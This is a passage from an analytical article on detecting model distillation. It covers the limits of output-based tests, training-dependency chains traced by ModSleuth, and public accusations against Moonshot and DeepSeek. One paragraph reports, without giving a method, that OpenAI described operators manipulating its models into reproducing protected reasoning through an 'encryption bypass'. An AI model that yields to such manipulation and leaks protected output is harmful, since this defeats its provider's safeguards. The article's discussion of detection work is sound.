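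The detection test can miss distillation from two teachers even when both have left a strong signal. Suppose the two teachers have average scores of 0.30 and 0.27, and every other candidate scores 0.05. The margin between the top two is only 0.03, below the threshold of 0.067 from the controlled experiments, so the test result would be negative. Removing the top-scoring teacher and repeating the test would raise the margin to 0.22 and could reveal the second teacher, but the auditor would need to account for the extra tests when calculating the false-positive rate.

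One model may also rewrite another's answers before the student is trained on them. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would then identify the original writer, the rewriter, both or neither. The original model might determine the steps of a solution while the rewriter determines its phrasing. A test based on grammatical patterns would probably favour the rewriter. A likelihood score depends on both content and phrasing, so its result would be harder to predict.

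### Teachers with teachers of their own

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) shows how complicated a model's history can be. The paper's system, ModSleuth, uses an AI agent to read technical reports, model descriptions, dataset pages and code. It records each model or dataset that contributed to a release, then looks for the models and datasets that contributed to those. The paper studies Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3, all of which have extensive public documentation.

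ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies that a second AI model confirmed from the cited documents, compared with 314 for the best general-purpose system tested. The second model came from the same company as ModSleuth's agent, so the two could share some errors. The longest chains of dependencies had eight steps. Adhikesaven and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because ModSleuth can find only what developers have disclosed.

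The main text of the paper on DR Tulu, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, attributes the training data to OpenAI's models. An appendix mentions additional data from another system, ScholarQA, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. A behavioural test that detected Claude's influence in DR Tulu could therefore be right about the source of the text, but it would not show that DR Tulu's developers had queried Claude to build a competitor. Adhikesaven and colleagues found several dependencies that even the original developers did not know about.

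Other chains might leave almost nothing for a behavioural test to find. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated the educational value of web pages, and developers used its ratings to train a small classifier, which selected pages for one of SmolLM3's training datasets. Llama influenced which pages SmolLM3 was trained on, but this process didn't train SmolLM3 to imitate Llama's writing. The same is true when one model judges another's answers during reinforcement learning, as Qwen3-32B did for some versions of Olmo 3.

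These connections also make it harder to find comparison models that never learned from the teacher. Across a wider set of dependencies than those of the four releases, Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Qwen models had directly contributed to the training of 167 other models and datasets, Llama models to 157, DeepSeek models to 81 and GPT-4 to 65. An auditor who wants 99 models that never learned from R1 would have to exclude its indirect descendants as well as its known students, and many of those connections may be undocumented.

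In the case studies, several training histories are possible because a model's teacher may itself have been distilled from another model. R1 may have been distilled from o1 and QwQ-32B from R1, or all three may have acquired a similar style from other sources. Ranking the possible teachers of R1 and QwQ-32B separately can't establish the whole chain, particularly when the two rankings use checkpoints of such different quality.

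Models with publicly documented training could provide better tests of these situations. DR Tulu, for instance, has a documented connection to Claude through an intermediate system. Auditors could check whether DistillDetect or SCOUT detects Claude's influence, and whether either method confuses it with the influence of the OpenAI models that supplied other training data.

### What Rawat and colleagues claim

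The abstract of the DistillDetect paper refers to "new evidence regarding potential distillation relationships" in the three cases. The section on the cases describes them more cautiously, as a "preliminary exploration" that can't support definitive conclusions, because real models may have several teachers and the candidates may have learned from one another. Rawat and colleagues call the GPT-OSS result highly uncertain.

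Bob Rotsted, one of the paper's six authors, works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research. The company has an interest in the outcome because the R1 result could support its accusation, made in a memo, that DeepSeek distilled US models. Rawat and colleagues cite a February 2026 Reuters report about the memo.

There is no sign that this connection changed the results. The paper also ranks R1 near the top for GPT-OSS, which is awkward for OpenAI, and the code is public. Independent researchers could repeat the R1 case with V3-Base as the checkpoint. OpenAI could go further by testing whether R1 predicts o1's original reasoning unusually well, since it has that reasoning. Outsiders would then need a way to verify the result without relying on OpenAI's word.

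The paper includes no responses from Qwen, DeepSeek or OpenAI to the three case studies.

### Output evidence in public accusations

Some of the behavioural evidence in public disputes has been much simpler than these tests. In July 2026, GenK's *Kimi K3 của Trung Quốc bất ngờ tự nhận là Claude* (2026) reported suspicions of distillation after Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, identified itself as Claude. Ten days later, RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) reported that Kimi no longer did so, and described two researchers' investigation into when various models identify themselves as a different model.

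The name a model gives itself is weak evidence of its teacher. Training on Claude's conversations could lead a student to call itself Claude, but so could training on web pages that contain such conversations. A developer can also change that name with a short instruction or a little fine-tuning, so a model that gives the right name may still have learned from another company's model.

On July 22, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, US officials accused the company of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that AI experts criticised the claim's lack of justification. Moonshot employee Randy Xian noted that Fable 5 became public on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15, and joked about training a new frontier model in 15 days.

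Xian's argument is strong against the idea that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable 5's output, but weaker against the idea that it used that output in a short final stage of fine-tuning. In Rawat and colleagues' experiments, about 1,000 answers were enough to improve a small student. Two weeks could be enough time to collect some answers and fine-tune an almost finished model. The dates therefore leave distillation possible, but they are not evidence that it happened.

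In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI repeated the allegation that Moonshot had used Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3. Their account of DeepSeek lists alleged teachers and the skills the company took from them, but includes no comparison of the models' outputs. The list doesn't include o1, so it doesn't corroborate the o1 result for R1.

Some of the dates in that account are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, after the original R1, as well as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that August and September, after the stated period. These models could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models. The allegations against Alibaba concern late 2025, months after it released QwQ-32B, so they are not evidence about whether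 that model learned from R1.

OpenAI, like Anthropic in February, relied on activity it had observed on its own service. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes operators who manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered reports that both companies had trained newer models on the output of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

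Even a reliable test might not establish that a developer broke the law. Karim (2026) argues in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that copyright is a poor fit for distillation. Copyright generally requires a human author, so a model's answers may not be protected. A student model also usually learns patterns of behaviour without copying the teacher's code or weights. A claim that a developer broke a provider's terms of use would depend on who obtained the answers and under what agreement, which an output test can't show.
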